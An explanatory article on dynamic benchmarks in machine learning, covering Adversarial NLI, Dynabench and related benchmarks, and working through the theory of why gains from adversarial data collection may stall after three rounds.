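# Limits of Dynamic Benchmarks for Evaluating Machine Learning Models

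## What a dynamic benchmark is

Machine learning researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark consists of a task, a set of examples with known answers, and a scoring rule. Most benchmarks don't change after publication, but a dynamic benchmark grows in rounds. In each round, people or programs search for examples that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data. Researchers then train a new model on the enlarged data, and the next round targets that model.

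The idea took hold around 2019 in natural language processing, the branch of machine learning that deals with text, where models had begun to score near the maximum on fixed tests within about a year. Its proponents hoped that models would keep improving as long as the rounds continued. But Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), who gave the idea its first mathematical theory in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, found that under their assumptions progress can stall after three rounds, even if annotators find the current model's mistakes perfectly. If that is right, the design itself limits progress, and hiring more or better annotators will not remove the limit.

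### Static benchmarks and the complaints about them

A static benchmark has one task and one fixed test set. Its makers draw examples from a single source, as independently as possible, and randomly split them into a training set and a test set. Model builders use the training set to build their models, and a model's score is its accuracy on the test set, the share of examples it gets right. Because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, this accuracy also estimates, within a calculable margin of error, how the model would do on new examples from that source.

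The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, is typical. Each example pairs an image caption, called the context, with a second sentence, called the hypothesis. The model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the context (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A successor, MultiNLI (MNLI), applies the same task to several genres of text.

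According to Meta AI's *DynaBench* page, static benchmarks saturate quickly, contain artifacts that models can exploit, encourage overfitting, and have poor metrics. A benchmark saturates when models reach human level or the top of the scale, after which its scores no longer separate good models from better ones. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) reports that this took about 18 years for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six for the image collection ImageNet, and about one for GLUE, a bundle of language tasks. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) notes that GLUE's creators had described solving it as beyond the methods of the day.

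Artifacts are accidental regularities in a dataset that let a model find the right answer without doing the intended task. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed a model only the hypotheses, without the contexts. It still got 71.8% of SNLI and 62% of MNLI right, where guessing would yield about 33%. The model could not have been judging what follows from contexts it never saw, so some part of every ordinary SNLI score must come from something else, such as the way people phrase contradictions. Image datasets also contain artifacts. In an early dataset of questions about pictures, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions that began with "how many".

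Teams can overfit to a test set without bad intent. Many teams use the same one for years and keep whatever changes raise the score, and some of those changes will suit only the peculiarities of its examples. The complaint about metrics is the broadest of the four. Kiela and colleagues point to models that beat the human score on a benchmark and then fail on simple examples written to probe them, and Meta AI argued that the figure to watch is how often a model errs when people interact with it.

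A more careful static benchmark could address some of these complaints. Its makers can look for artifacts before publication or keep the test answers secret. But a harder fixed test only postpones saturation, which is the complaint that the dynamic design addresses most directly.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

Most later work is modeled on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset that researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina built in 2019. They hired annotators through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

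An annotator receives a short passage and a target label. If the label is "contradiction", the annotator tries to write a hypothesis that is definitely incorrect given the passage but that the model labels as something else. The annotator immediately sees the probability the model gives to each label. If the model is wrong, the annotator explains why it may have erred, and the task ends. If the model is right, the annotator tries again, up to five times in the first round and up to ten times in later rounds.

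When the model's answer differs from the annotator's label, the annotator may be the one who is wrong, so two other people also label the pair. If both agree with the annotator, the example is kept. If they split, a third person breaks the tie. If the annotator and verifiers still disagree, the example is discarded. The organisers paid a bonus only for model errors that passed this check. According to the context in one second-round example, melee weapons are used for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The annotator had to contradict this and wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered "entailment". The first and third verifiers chose "contradiction" and the second chose "neutral", so the example entered the benchmark.

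At the end of the round, the organisers put both the model's correct answers and its errors into the training set, without verifying the correct answers. They put only verified errors into the development and test sets. They then trained a new model on the old and new data, put it in the loop as the model for annotators to fool, and started another round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
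| Model in the loop | BERT-Large | Set of RoBERTa models | Stronger set of RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | The same, plus the fact-checking set FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others |
| Training / test examples | 16,946 / 1,000 | 45,460 / 1,000 | 100,459 / 1,200 |
| Verified errors, as share of examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
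| Mean attempts per context | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean seconds per verified error | 199 | 355 | 284 |

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa is Facebook's more thoroughly trained version of it. In rounds 2 and 3, a program picked a RoBERTa model at random for each attempt so that annotators could not learn the quirks of a single one. The share of verified errors fell by more than half after the first round. The small rise in round 3 seems to come from the new kinds of text, since the share fell again on Wikipedia passages alone, to 6.9%. Nie and colleagues interpret the overall decline as evidence of better models, provided that annotators stay equally good and contexts equally hard from round to round. This is a demanding condition, as the change of sources in round 3 illustrates.

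The resulting tests were very hard for the models of 2019. RoBERTa, trained on all the available data, including all three rounds, scored 73.8% on the first test, 48.9% on the second and 44.4% on the third. A version given only the hypotheses scored 42.8% on the third, so adding the context raised the score by less than two points. A year later GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, scored barely better than chance when given only a few examples.

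Scores on ANLI have risen since, though less than on most tests of that age. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six open models on round 3, up to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. None scored above 70%, even with several worked examples in the prompt, while the best of them reached 80 to 90% on some older inference benchmarks. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026), published in November, reports results for six smaller models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families. Without examples, they scored between 45.5 and 61.5 on a measure that averages over the three labels. The best result with examples was 66.8, from Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. ANLI therefore still separates small and mid-size open models, but neither set of results covers the strongest models of 2026. Developers' own reports don't fill the gap, since Madaan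 and colleagues found that among major language-model releases up to late 2024, only GPT-3's included a score on any inference benchmark. It is therefore unclear whether ANLI is still difficult for frontier models.

A dynamic benchmark becomes static once its rounds stop, though its examples were still chosen in an unusual way. ANLI's three rounds are now a fixed dataset, and *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) uses them as a harder companion to SNLI. Replacing the text with graphs lowers the score of that paper's system by 1.9 points on SNLI and by between 9 and 14 on ANLI.

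### Dynabench

In September 2020 Facebook AI, now Meta AI, launched Dynabench, a public website for the procedure. Anyone could try to fool a model, other people verified the results, and task owners could open a new round once stronger models existed. The first four tasks were natural language inference, question answering, sentiment classification, and hate speech detection. The natural language inference task took over the ANLI data and started a fourth round.

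The hate speech project is the most careful use of this design. Its organisers hired and trained analysts instead of relying on crowdworkers, and ran four rounds against a RoBERTa model initially trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. For about half of the entries after the first round, the analysts also wrote a minimally altered version with the opposite label, which helps to locate where the model's classification changes. Kiela and colleagues report that verified model errors made up 44% of the 41,255 examples, and that the last round's model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests. The 44% figure measures how easily the analysts could fool the models, not how often the models would err on ordinary posts. The HateCheck score is better evidence of improvement because the test was separate from the data collection process.

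The launch announcement claimed that "the process cannot saturate", which is more than such results could support. In one sense the claim is nearly true by definition, because there is material for another round as long as people can find errors. But people could keep finding new errors even if the models built on that material never improved. Collecting the examples also costs money, which Kiela and colleagues put at about a dollar per example for ANLI, against roughly 50 cents for SNLI and 64 cents for MNLI. They expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool.

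The platform still grew quickly, reaching 24 tasks, 38 rounds of collection and 559,229 examples by April 2022, according to *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022). By then, researchers could set up a new task by writing a short configuration file instead of spending months programming. Some tasks did not involve collecting examples that models got wrong. For example, the organisers of a translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs used the site to receive and rank models, not to collect data.

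Meta has since handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for its speed tests of AI hardware, which later merged it with a sister project on dataset quality. The July 2025 version of MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page still listed collecting adversarial examples as a purpose and adding three new tasks a year as a goal. It also listed a lasting source of funding among the things to find. A later use of the site looks more like the translation contest. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, with leaderboards hosted on Dynabench. A test's presence on the platform therefore doesn't reliably show that it is a dynamic benchmark.

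### Other benchmarks that change

The word "dynamic" is also applied to benchmarks that are not built around a model's errors. *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys some two dozen benchmarks under that heading. Large language models learn from text gathered across the internet, which may include the questions and answers of published tests, so a model can score well from memory. Nearly all the benchmarks in the survey were built to avoid this contamination. The survey defines a dynamic benchmark as a dataset plus a function that alters it over time to avoid contamination, with no reference to what a model gets wrong.

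One remedy is to update the test regularly with recent material. LiveBench adds questions every few months from sources such as recent mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests. Another approach is to generate questions by rule. GSM-Symbolic turns school mathematics problems into templates and fills the blanks at random, while DyVal builds a random graph of calculations, translates it into words and asks for the final value. A third approach uses a language model to rewrite the items of an existing benchmark. All of these methods have faults, but the faults don't come from choosing questions because a model gets them wrong. In one partly machine-written test, for example, human checkers found about 10% of the items unfaithful or unanswerable.

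Live preference arenas also change from day to day. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The arena ranks the models from these votes. Visitors can ask whatever they like, and a request doesn't have to make a model fail to be included.

Adversarial filtering is the technique closest to dynamic benchmarking, and people often confuse the two. A researcher runs a chosen model over an existing dataset and removes the examples that the model finds easy. The model's failures therefore determine which examples remain, which affects how models rank on the filtered dataset. Unlike a dynamic benchmark, filtering adds no examples, so any case missing from the original data is still missing afterwards. Shirali and colleagues mention filtering and renewed test sets as related techniques but leave both outside their theory.

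TreeEval is a borderline case. A language model acts as examiner and chooses each follow-up question based on the last answer, so the course of the test depends on the model being tested. But the questions are used to grade that model, and no later model has to be trained on them. The argument about limits applies only if a model's failures determine which examples are added to the data and the next model is trained on the enlarged data. ANLI and the original Dynabench tasks meet both conditions. In their survey, Chen and colleagues classify Dynabench among benchmarks written by a language model, although Dynabench was distinctive because people wrote its examples.

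### Inducing better models and measuring the models there are

People want a benchmark to help produce better models, by supplying training data and a goal to work toward, and to measure how good existing models are. A static benchmark divides its data to keep these two uses separate. Dynabench's founders expected to use a single stream of model failures both to assess current models and to train stronger ones.

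BERT-Large scored 86.7% on MNLI but zero on the test set from ANLI's first round. The zero was guaranteed, because that test set contains only examples BERT-Large had already got wrong. The score therefore doesn't measure how well BERT-Large handles inference, even if the examples are excellent for training.

Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data with the same amount of adversarial data from ANLI. Accuracy on ANLI's three development sets rose from 45.1, 26.1 and 27.1% to 72.6, 42.9 and 42.0%, while accuracy on SNLI and MNLI changed by half a point or less. Whether this makes the model better depends on which cases it needs to handle and how often each comes up.

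Shirali and colleagues assume a target distribution, which is the full population of cases that matter and how often each occurs. They count a dynamic benchmark as successful if it leads to a model that makes very few errors on that population. An initially low error rate is not enough, because a model that is right 95% of the time can still do badly in practice if the cases people care about fall mostly within the other 5%. Because this definition judges a benchmark by the model it leads to, their theorem that progress can stall after three rounds describes a limit on how useful the collected failures can be as training data. It leaves open how well the same failures would work as a test.

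A test made of examples that a model got wrong may omit ordinary cases that the task requires. Its scores also depend on which model annotators were trying to fool, which makes them awkward to compare across rounds or between models. These problems would limit the benchmark's use for measurement even if every round produced a better model than the last. Wrong and disputed labels are the only problem that directly affects both training and measurement. The next model learns mistakes from such labels in the training data, and defensible answers are marked as errors when such labels are in the test.

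## A mathematical model and the gain from three rounds

Shirali and colleagues reduce a dynamic benchmark to four operations to find out whether training on collected failures leads to better models. Builders turn data into a model, annotators use a model to collect new data, and an organiser can merge several models into one or several datasets into one. A benchmark design is a diagram of which operation feeds which. In the simplest design, the path dynamic benchmark, model building and data collection alternate in a single line. This design is also the closest to Adversarial NLI and the original Dynabench tasks.

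The theory deals with distributions of cases instead of samples, so its results don't depend on how many examples an organiser can collect.

### Risk, failures and the three steps

Let f be the true classifier, which gives every case x, such as a film review, its correct label. A model h is another classifier, and its error set contains the cases where h(x) differs from f(x). The risk of h on a distribution P, written R(h, P), is the probability that a random case from P is in the error set.

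The failure distribution of h is the target distribution D restricted to this error set, which means discarding every case that h gets right and scaling up the frequencies of the rest to add up to one. Suppose h misjudges 4% of all reviews, and three quarters of those are sarcastic and the rest are full of spelling mistakes. The failure distribution then consists of 75% sarcastic and 25% misspelled reviews, and h scores zero on it.

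Model building is a procedure A that takes a distribution and returns a classifier from some family H, for example all the classifiers that a neural network of a certain design can represent. A stands for the combined efforts of everyone who competes on the benchmark. Shirali and colleagues don't assume that these efforts find the best classifier in H. They assume an ε-approximate risk minimizer, which means that on any distribution P

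R(A(P), P) ≤ (lowest risk on P of any classifier in H) + ε.

They also assume for now that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true classifier f belongs to H, so the lowest risk is zero. Under this assumption, A always returns a classifier with risk of at most ε on the data it receives.

The benchmark begins with the starting distribution D₀, which contains only cases that also occur in D. Each round t, counting from zero, has three steps:

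1. Build a model on the current data: hₜ = A(Dₜ).
2. Collect its failures: Fₜ = D restricted to the cases where hₜ(x) ≠ f(x).
3. Mix the starting distribution with all the failures so far: Dₜ₊₁ = mix(D₀, F₀, F₁, …, Fₜ).

If all parts of the mixture have equal weight, h₁ trains on half ordinary data and half failures of h₀. The next model, h₂, trains on equal thirds of ordinary data, failures of h₀ and failures of h₁. Only 10% of the tenth model's training data would be ordinary. After the last round, the organiser combines the models by majority vote.

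Step 2 requires annotators who find every kind of failure, in the proportions in which it occurs in D. Real annotators write whatever they think will fool the model, and the examples that do may not resemble its typical mistakes. Shirali and colleagues point out that this optimistic assumption strengthens their negative results, since there is little reason to use a design that stalls even with ideal annotators. But it weakens their positive results, including the gain from three rounds, and they concede that it is unclear how far those results can guide practice.

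The model also holds ε fixed as failures accumulate in the data. This assumption is demanding because it requires builders to do as well on a mixture of hard cases as they did on ordinary data.

### Why the risk must fall far below ε

If D₀ equals D, the first model already has a risk of at most ε on D, which is what a static benchmark with the same builders would achieve. A dynamic benchmark that ends at ε is therefore no better than a static one, and Shirali and colleagues ask whether it can get well below ε.

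The rarer the cases that people care about, the further below ε the risk needs to be. Suppose ε = 0.05 and 2% of the messages to a medical helpline describe an emergency. A classifier that misjudges all of these emergencies can still have a risk of 0.02, which is within the guarantee. In general, the error rate on a group can be as high as the overall risk divided by the group's share of D. Ensuring an error rate of at most 10% on the emergencies would therefore require an overall risk of at most 0.002, which is 1/25 of ε.

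Giving the emergencies more weight in D could be a simpler solution if somebody knows in advance which group matters, but dynamic benchmarks are attractive mainly when nobody has that knowledge.

### If model building were perfect

Suppose first that ε is zero, so each model makes no mistakes on its own training distribution. That distribution includes the failures of every earlier model, so no model repeats an earlier model's error.

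It follows that at most 1/α models can have a risk above α on D, however many rounds the benchmark runs (Lemma 3.1 in the paper). The error set of each such model covers more than α of D, and since the error sets don't overlap, together they can't cover more than the whole of D. With α = 0.01, at most 100 models can err on more than 1% of cases.

The lemma does not show which models those are, and the latest one may be among them. An organiser could pick a model at random from a long sequence, since most must be good. But the organiser would need 2,000 rounds to have a 95% chance of picking a model with a risk of at most 1%. Shirali and colleagues knew of no dynamic benchmark study that had run more than 20 rounds.

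A majority vote reduces risk much faster. According to Proposition 3.2, the vote of three or more models has zero risk on D. With three models, the vote is wrong on a case only if at least two of them are wrong, which never happens because no two models share an error.

Suppose D₀ contains only plainly worded reviews. The first model, h₀, classifies those perfectly but misclassifies sarcastic ones. Annotators then add sarcastic reviews, so h₁ learns to classify them, but it may misclassify reviews written in dialect. After training on both sarcastic and dialect reviews, h₂ might still misclassify reviews that quote other reviews at length. Only one of the three models fails on each of these kinds of review, so the majority vote is still correct.

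All of this gain comes from filling gaps in the ordinary data. If D₀ gave some weight to every case in D, a perfect builder would produce a perfect model in the first round, and annotators would find no errors. Real builders also make mistakes on kinds of cases that their data contain, so the argument must allow for recurring errors.

### The proof for approximate model building

When ε is above zero, h₁ may repeat some of h₀'s errors, but not many, because those errors make up half of its training data. Theorem 3.4 uses this to bound the risk of the three-model vote when every mixture has equal weights.

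Write E₀, E₁ and E₂ for the error sets of the three models, and Pr for probability under D. The share of h₀'s failures that h₁ repeats is Pr(E₁ | E₀), which is the same thing as the risk of h₁ on F₀. Since the risk on a mixture is the weighted average of the risks on its parts, the builders' guarantee gives one inequality per round:

- R(h₀, D₀) ≤ ε
- ½ R(h₁, D₀) + ½ Pr(E₁ | E₀) ≤ ε
- ⅓ R(h₂, D₀) + ⅓ Pr(E₂ | E₀) + ⅓ Pr(E₂ | E₁) ≤ ε

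None of these terms can be negative, so h₁ has a risk of at most 2ε on D₀ and fails on at most a fraction 2ε of the examples that h₀ gets wrong. Likewise, h₂ fails on at most a fraction 3ε of the examples that h₀ gets wrong, and at most a fraction 3ε of those that h₁ gets wrong.

Turning these shares into amounts of D requires knowing how large the error sets of h₀ and h₁ are on D, but the inequalities only limit their size on D₀. The proof therefore uses a distance d between the two distributions. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often on one distribution than on the other, and d is the largest such difference over all pairs. It lies between 0 and 1. Because the true classifier f is in H and a model's risk is how often it disagrees with f, a model's risk on D exceeds its risk on D₀ by at most d.

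The distance comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which studies problems such as adapting a spam filter from one group of users to a new one. (Ben-David and colleagues define it with an extra factor of 2, which Shirali and colleagues drop.) The distance counts only differences that classifiers in H can detect. For example, let 95% of D be distributed like D₀, and let the other 5% be sarcastic reviews, which D₀ lacks. Then d is at most 0.05, and it equals 0.05 if H contains two classifiers that disagree on every sarcastic review and nowhere else. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate the distance from unlabeled samples when H is not too complex. A benchmark organiser would still need a sample from D, which may be hard to get if the point of the benchmark is to discover what D₀ leaves out.

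With this distance, h₀ errs on at most ε + d of D, and h₁ on at most 2ε + d. Multiplying each of these by the largest share of failures that a later model can repeat gives the errors that each pair has in common:

- h₀ and h₁ share at most (ε + d) × 2ε = 2ε² + 2εd
- h₀ and h₂ share at most (ε + d) × 3ε = 3ε² + 3εd
- h₁ and h₂ share at most (2ε + d) × 3ε = 6ε² + 3εd

The vote can be wrong only where at least two models are wrong, so its risk is at most the sum of the three lines:

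R(majority vote of h₀, h₁, h₂, on D) ≤ 11ε² + 8εd.

If d is no larger than some fixed multiple of ε, the whole bound is of order ε². Shirali and colleagues work with two labels and expect their main arguments to extend to more labels. This proof extends to tasks with three labels, such as natural language inference, because two correct votes out of three are always a majority.

### What the bound amounts to in numbers

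Squaring a number shrinks it only if it is already small, and the factor 11 offsets part of the gain. The table compares the guarantee for the first model alone, ε + d, with the guarantee for the vote.

| ε | First model, d = 0 | Vote of three, d = 0 | First model, d = 0.10 | Vote of three, d = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0275 | 0.15 | 0.0675 |
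| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.0091 |

With d = 0, the bound for the vote is below ε only if ε is below 1/11, or about 0.09, so it gives no improvement for builders who err on 10% of cases. Those who err on 5% can expect to cut their errors nearly in half, and those who err on 1%, by a factor of nine.

When ordinary data miss part of the target population, the 8εd term soon dominates. At ε = 0.01 and d = 0.10, it accounts for 0.008 of the 0.0091. The vote's guarantee is then worse than at d = 0, but it improves on the first model by a factor of twelve, compared with nine at d = 0. This supports the original case for dynamic benchmarks, because ideal annotators give the largest relative improvement when the ordinary data have gaps.

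The threshold of 1/11 comes from a loose bound in the proof, not from the design itself. The proof allows h₂ to repeat a share 3ε of h₀'s failures and also a share 3ε of h₁'s, although the third inequality limits the two shares to 3ε in total. It also allows h₁ to err on the full 2ε of ordinary data and repeat failures of h₀ as well, which can't both happen. With these limits enforced and d = 0, the worst case is an h₁ that errs on 2ε of D without repeating any failure of h₀, followed by an h₂ whose only errors repeat 3ε of h₁'s failures. The vote is then wrong on at most 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² of D, which is below ε whenever ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.10, which is above 1/11, the vote's risk would be at most 0.06, so there is still a gain.

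Even so, the language models of 2019 were barely accurate enough. RoBERTa, trained on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI, still got 26.2% of the first round's test set wrong. If half of a mixture consists of examples like these, the model's risk is 13.1% even if it makes no mistakes on the ordinary half. Setting ε = 0.131 and d = 0 gives 0.19 under the published bound and 0.10 under the tighter count. The comparison is crude because the annotators' examples were not a fair sample of the model's failures and the training data was limited. But it suggests that a squared error offered little benefit at the time on a task this difficult.

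The theorem also doesn't imply that the individual models get better. The bound on each model's error on the starting distribution rises from ε to 2ε to 3ε over the three rounds, because ordinary data make up less and less of the mixture. At ε = 0.05 and d = 0, the three models may err on up to 5%, 10% and 15% of cases, while their vote errs on at most 2.75%. These are upper bounds, and actual models may well do better, but the proven gain comes from the models making different mistakes. Adversarial NLI didn't combine the models from successive rounds by vote, so Theorem 3.4's guarantee doesn't apply to the models it produced.

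In the worst case, adding rounds after the third lowers the vote's risk by at most a constant factor, because Shirali and colleagues prove that further rounds can leave the risk at ε²/8 or higher.

### Schapire's three classifiers

Training three classifiers in turn on each other's mistakes and letting them vote is an older idea. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) used it to show that a learning procedure only slightly better than guessing can be converted into one as accurate as desired, which answered a question raised by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant. The technique became known as boosting. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which Schapire coauthored, adapts it to language models by requesting worked solutions only for problems that the current group of models gets wrong.

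Let α be the error rate that the procedure achieves on any distribution. It plays the same role as ε does above. Schapire's construction has three stages:

1. Train the first classifier on cases from D.
2. For each case in the second training set, flip a coin. On heads, draw from D until a case comes up that the first classifier gets right. On tails, draw until one comes up that it gets wrong. Train the second classifier on the result.
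3. Draw from D and keep only the cases on which the first two classifiers disagree. Train the third classifier on those.

The final answer is the majority vote. When the first two classifiers agree, their answer stands, and otherwise the third decides.

The error of this vote is easy to work out if each classifier errs at exactly the rate α on its own training distribution. Let u be the share of the first classifier's failures that the second repeats, and let v be the share of the first classifier's successes that the second gets wrong. Successes and failures are equally common in the second training set, so u and v average to α, and v = 2α − u. Both classifiers are wrong on αu of D, and there the vote is lost. They disagree on α(1 − u) + (1 − α)v of D, and the third classifier gets a share α of those cases wrong. The total error is

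αu + α[α(1 − u) + (1 − α)(2α − u)] = 3α² − 2α³.

The u cancels, so the result doesn't depend on how many of the second classifier's errors repeat old mistakes and how many are new. It equals the error rate of a vote among three classifiers whose mistakes are statistically independent. Choosing the training data this way therefore gives the same error rate as independence would, without having to assume independence. Schapire proves that the same expression is an upper bound when the classifiers' error rates are at most α.

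Schapire's bound is 0.028 at α = 0.10, compared with 0.11 for the path dynamic benchmark. At α = 0.05 the bounds are 0.00725 and 0.0275, and at α = 0.01 they are about 0.0003 and 0.0011. Schapire's bound is below α for every α between zero and one half, so the construction helps even very weak learners. Schapire could therefore apply it repeatedly to its own output until the error was as small as desired. The path dynamic benchmark has no such step, because it keeps adding data for single models and combines them by vote only at the end.

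The two designs choose nearly the same data for the second classifier. If D₀ equals D, half of the path benchmark's mixture is ordinary data, almost all of which h₀ gets right, and the other half is h₀'s failures. The designs differ at the third classifier. Schapire discards the cases that h₀ and h₁ both get right and those that both get wrong, because h₂ cannot change the majority vote on them. The path benchmark keeps both kinds. Its ordinary third consists mostly of cases that h₀ and h₁ both get right, and any case that both get wrong enters the mixture twice, once as a failure of each.

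An organiser who wanted the smaller bound could copy Schapire's third stage fairly easily. A program can run two models on cases drawn from D and keep those on which they disagree, so people would label only those cases. Collecting failures by random draws is much slower. If a model errs on 1% of D, finding one failure requires drawing and labelling about 100 cases on average. Annotators who try to fool the model find failures much faster, but those failures no longer occur in the same proportions as in D, and both proofs require that they do.

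## Why more rounds may bring no further gain

Unlike repeating Schapire's construction, adding rounds to a path dynamic benchmark is not guaranteed to shrink the error as far as desired. Shirali and colleagues prove that if builders may err on a share ε of their data in every round, the risk of the final vote can stay at ε²/8 or above, however many rounds are run.

### The theorem

The order of the conditions in their Theorem 3.5 matters, because it determines who could do something about the stall:

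1. Take any ε for which 1/ε is a whole number, any number of rounds from three up, and any mixing weights.
2. Then there is a target distribution D such that,
3. for every true classifier f in H and every starting distribution D₀ that contains only cases from D,
4. some sequence of models meets the builders' guarantee in every round, and yet
5. every weighted majority vote of these models has a risk of at least ε²/8 on D.

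The organiser controls the number of rounds, the mixing weights, the voting weights and perhaps the starting data, but progress can stall whatever they choose. The proof holds even if the organiser picks the mixing weights round by round, after seeing the failures.

The theorem, however, shows a stall only for some sequences of models. Its opening words, "for any ε-approximate risk minimizer", can be misread as meaning that every team of builders must stall. Builders who make no errors also count as ε-approximate risk minimizers, and the vote of three of their models has zero risk. The theorem therefore shows that a guarantee of ε per round is too weak to rule out a stall. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that other sequences may reach an arbitrarily small risk. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt works,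 accordingly says that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

The proof also requires H to have a VC dimension of at least 8/ε². The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For ε = 0.1, H must therefore contain a classifier for each of the 2⁸⁰⁰ ways to label some set of 800 cases. This condition ensures that H includes the badly behaved models used in the proof. Large neural networks easily meet it, since they can memorise random labels for far more than 800 examples.

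Less flexible models can stall too. Theorem C.2 in the same paper gives a similar bound for a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of at most 4. The cases lie on a number line, and each classifier gives one label inside up to two intervals and the other label everywhere else. The theorem needs the additional assumption that the cases have the same frequency order under D₀ as under D. These classifiers can err only on whole stretches of the line, so the proof can't use errors scattered across whichever cases are rare in D₀.

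### Twenty models with one mistake in common

The proof constructs the bad sequence explicitly, and it is small enough to follow by hand. Let ε = 0.1, let D consist of 800 equally likely cases, and let D₀ equal D. Builders may then err on up to 10% of their training data. The sequence begins with 20 models, each wrong on exactly 20 cases:

| Model | Cases it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| h₀ | 1 and 2–20 |
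| h₁ | 1 and 21–39 |
| h₂ | 1 and 40–58 |
| … | … |
| h₁₉ | 1 and 363–381 |

Every model gets case 1 wrong, and no two models share any other error. Each model has a risk of 20/800, or 2.5%.

The builders keep their guarantee on the data each model trains on. A model errs on 2.5% of the ordinary data. On an earlier model's failures, it errs only on case 1, one of 20 equally likely cases, so its error rate there is 5%. Its error rate on any mixture of these parts is therefore between 2.5% and 5%. With equal weights, h₁ errs on 3.75% of its training data and h₁₉ on about 4.9%. These error rates are at most half what the guarantee allows, but the models still get case 1 wrong.

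Case 1 comes back in every round, but the organiser can do little about it. The mixing weights determine how much each failure distribution counts, and case 1 makes up 1/20 of each one. Even if the organiser dropped the ordinary data completely, case 1 would have only 5% of the weight, and builders can ignore any case that has 10% or less.

When the 20 models vote with equal weights, the vote is wrong only on case 1, which every model gets wrong. On each of cases 2 to 381, a single model errs and the other 19 outvote it, and all 20 get cases 382 to 800 right. The risk of the vote is therefore 1/800, which equals ε²/8. Other voting weights can't correct case 1, and they can add errors if one model gets more than half of the total weight. The vote of the first three models already has a risk of 1/800, so rounds 4 to 20 don't reduce it further.

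If case 1 stands for the emergencies among a helpline's messages, the vote gets every one of them wrong, even though its risk is only 0.125%.

If D₀ differs from D, the cases are numbered from the rarest in D₀ to the most common. All the errors then fall on the 381 rarest cases, and no 20 of these can make up more than 5% of D₀, so the proof still holds. This ordering makes the example less artificial, since models are likely to fail on cases that are rare in ordinary data.

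From round 21 on, the builders can return old models. With equal weights, h₂₀ trains on 21 parts, each with a weight of about 4.8%. If h₂₀ is a copy of h₀, it gets all of h₀'s failures wrong, which adds 4.8 percentage points to its error. It also errs on 5% of each of the other 19 failure distributions, which adds 4.5 points, and its errors on ordinary data add 0.1. The total is 9.4%, still within the guarantee. The next model can be a copy of h₁, and so on. If the weights are unequal, the builders can copy whichever of the original 20 models has the least total weight on its failures. Twenty weights that add up to at most 1 can't all exceed 1/20, so at least one model's failures have a total weight of 5% or less. A copy of that model errs on at most 9.75% of the data. The sequence can therefore go on forever without the vote's risk falling below 1/800.

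### The gap between 11 and 1/8

When D₀ equals D, three rounds guarantee a risk of at most 11ε², and no number of rounds can guarantee less than ε²/8. Further rounds therefore can't improve the guarantee from ε² to ε³, and in this sense Shirali and colleagues are right to conclude that three rounds are optimal and that "there is no provable benefit to dynamic data collection beyond three rounds". But the constants differ by a factor of 88, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large reduction in the guaranteed risk from a few more rounds. At ε = 0.1, the two bounds are 11% and 0.125%.

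Most of the gap comes from loose steps in the proofs. The tighter count for three models gives 6ε² instead of 11ε². The 8 in the lower bound comes from three halvings. The first two arise because the bad models use only half of their error allowance on ordinary data and only half on failures, which leaves room for the copies after round 20. The third arises because the proof uses twice as many cases as it would need for D₀ = D, so that it works for every D₀.

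A benchmark with few rounds and D₀ = D needs none of this slack. At ε = 0.1, suppose there are 100 equally likely cases and up to 11 models, each wrong on case 1 and on nine cases that no other model gets wrong. Each model errs on exactly 10% of the ordinary data and 10% of every earlier model's failures, so it just meets the guarantee. A vote of three or more of these models is wrong only on case 1, which gives an error rate of 1%, or ε². Adversarial NLI and the hate speech project both ran fewer than eleven rounds. Within that range, rounds after the third could at best lower the guaranteed risk from 6% to 1%, a factor of 6 instead of 88. That reduction would still be useful, but nobody has proved that extra rounds achieve it.

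### Whether the models forget

Shirali and colleagues attribute the stall to "a form of catastrophic forgetting". The term comes from research on continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another and may lose an old skill while learning a new one. They add that after three rounds there is provably no way to retain knowledge of cases that earlier models got right.

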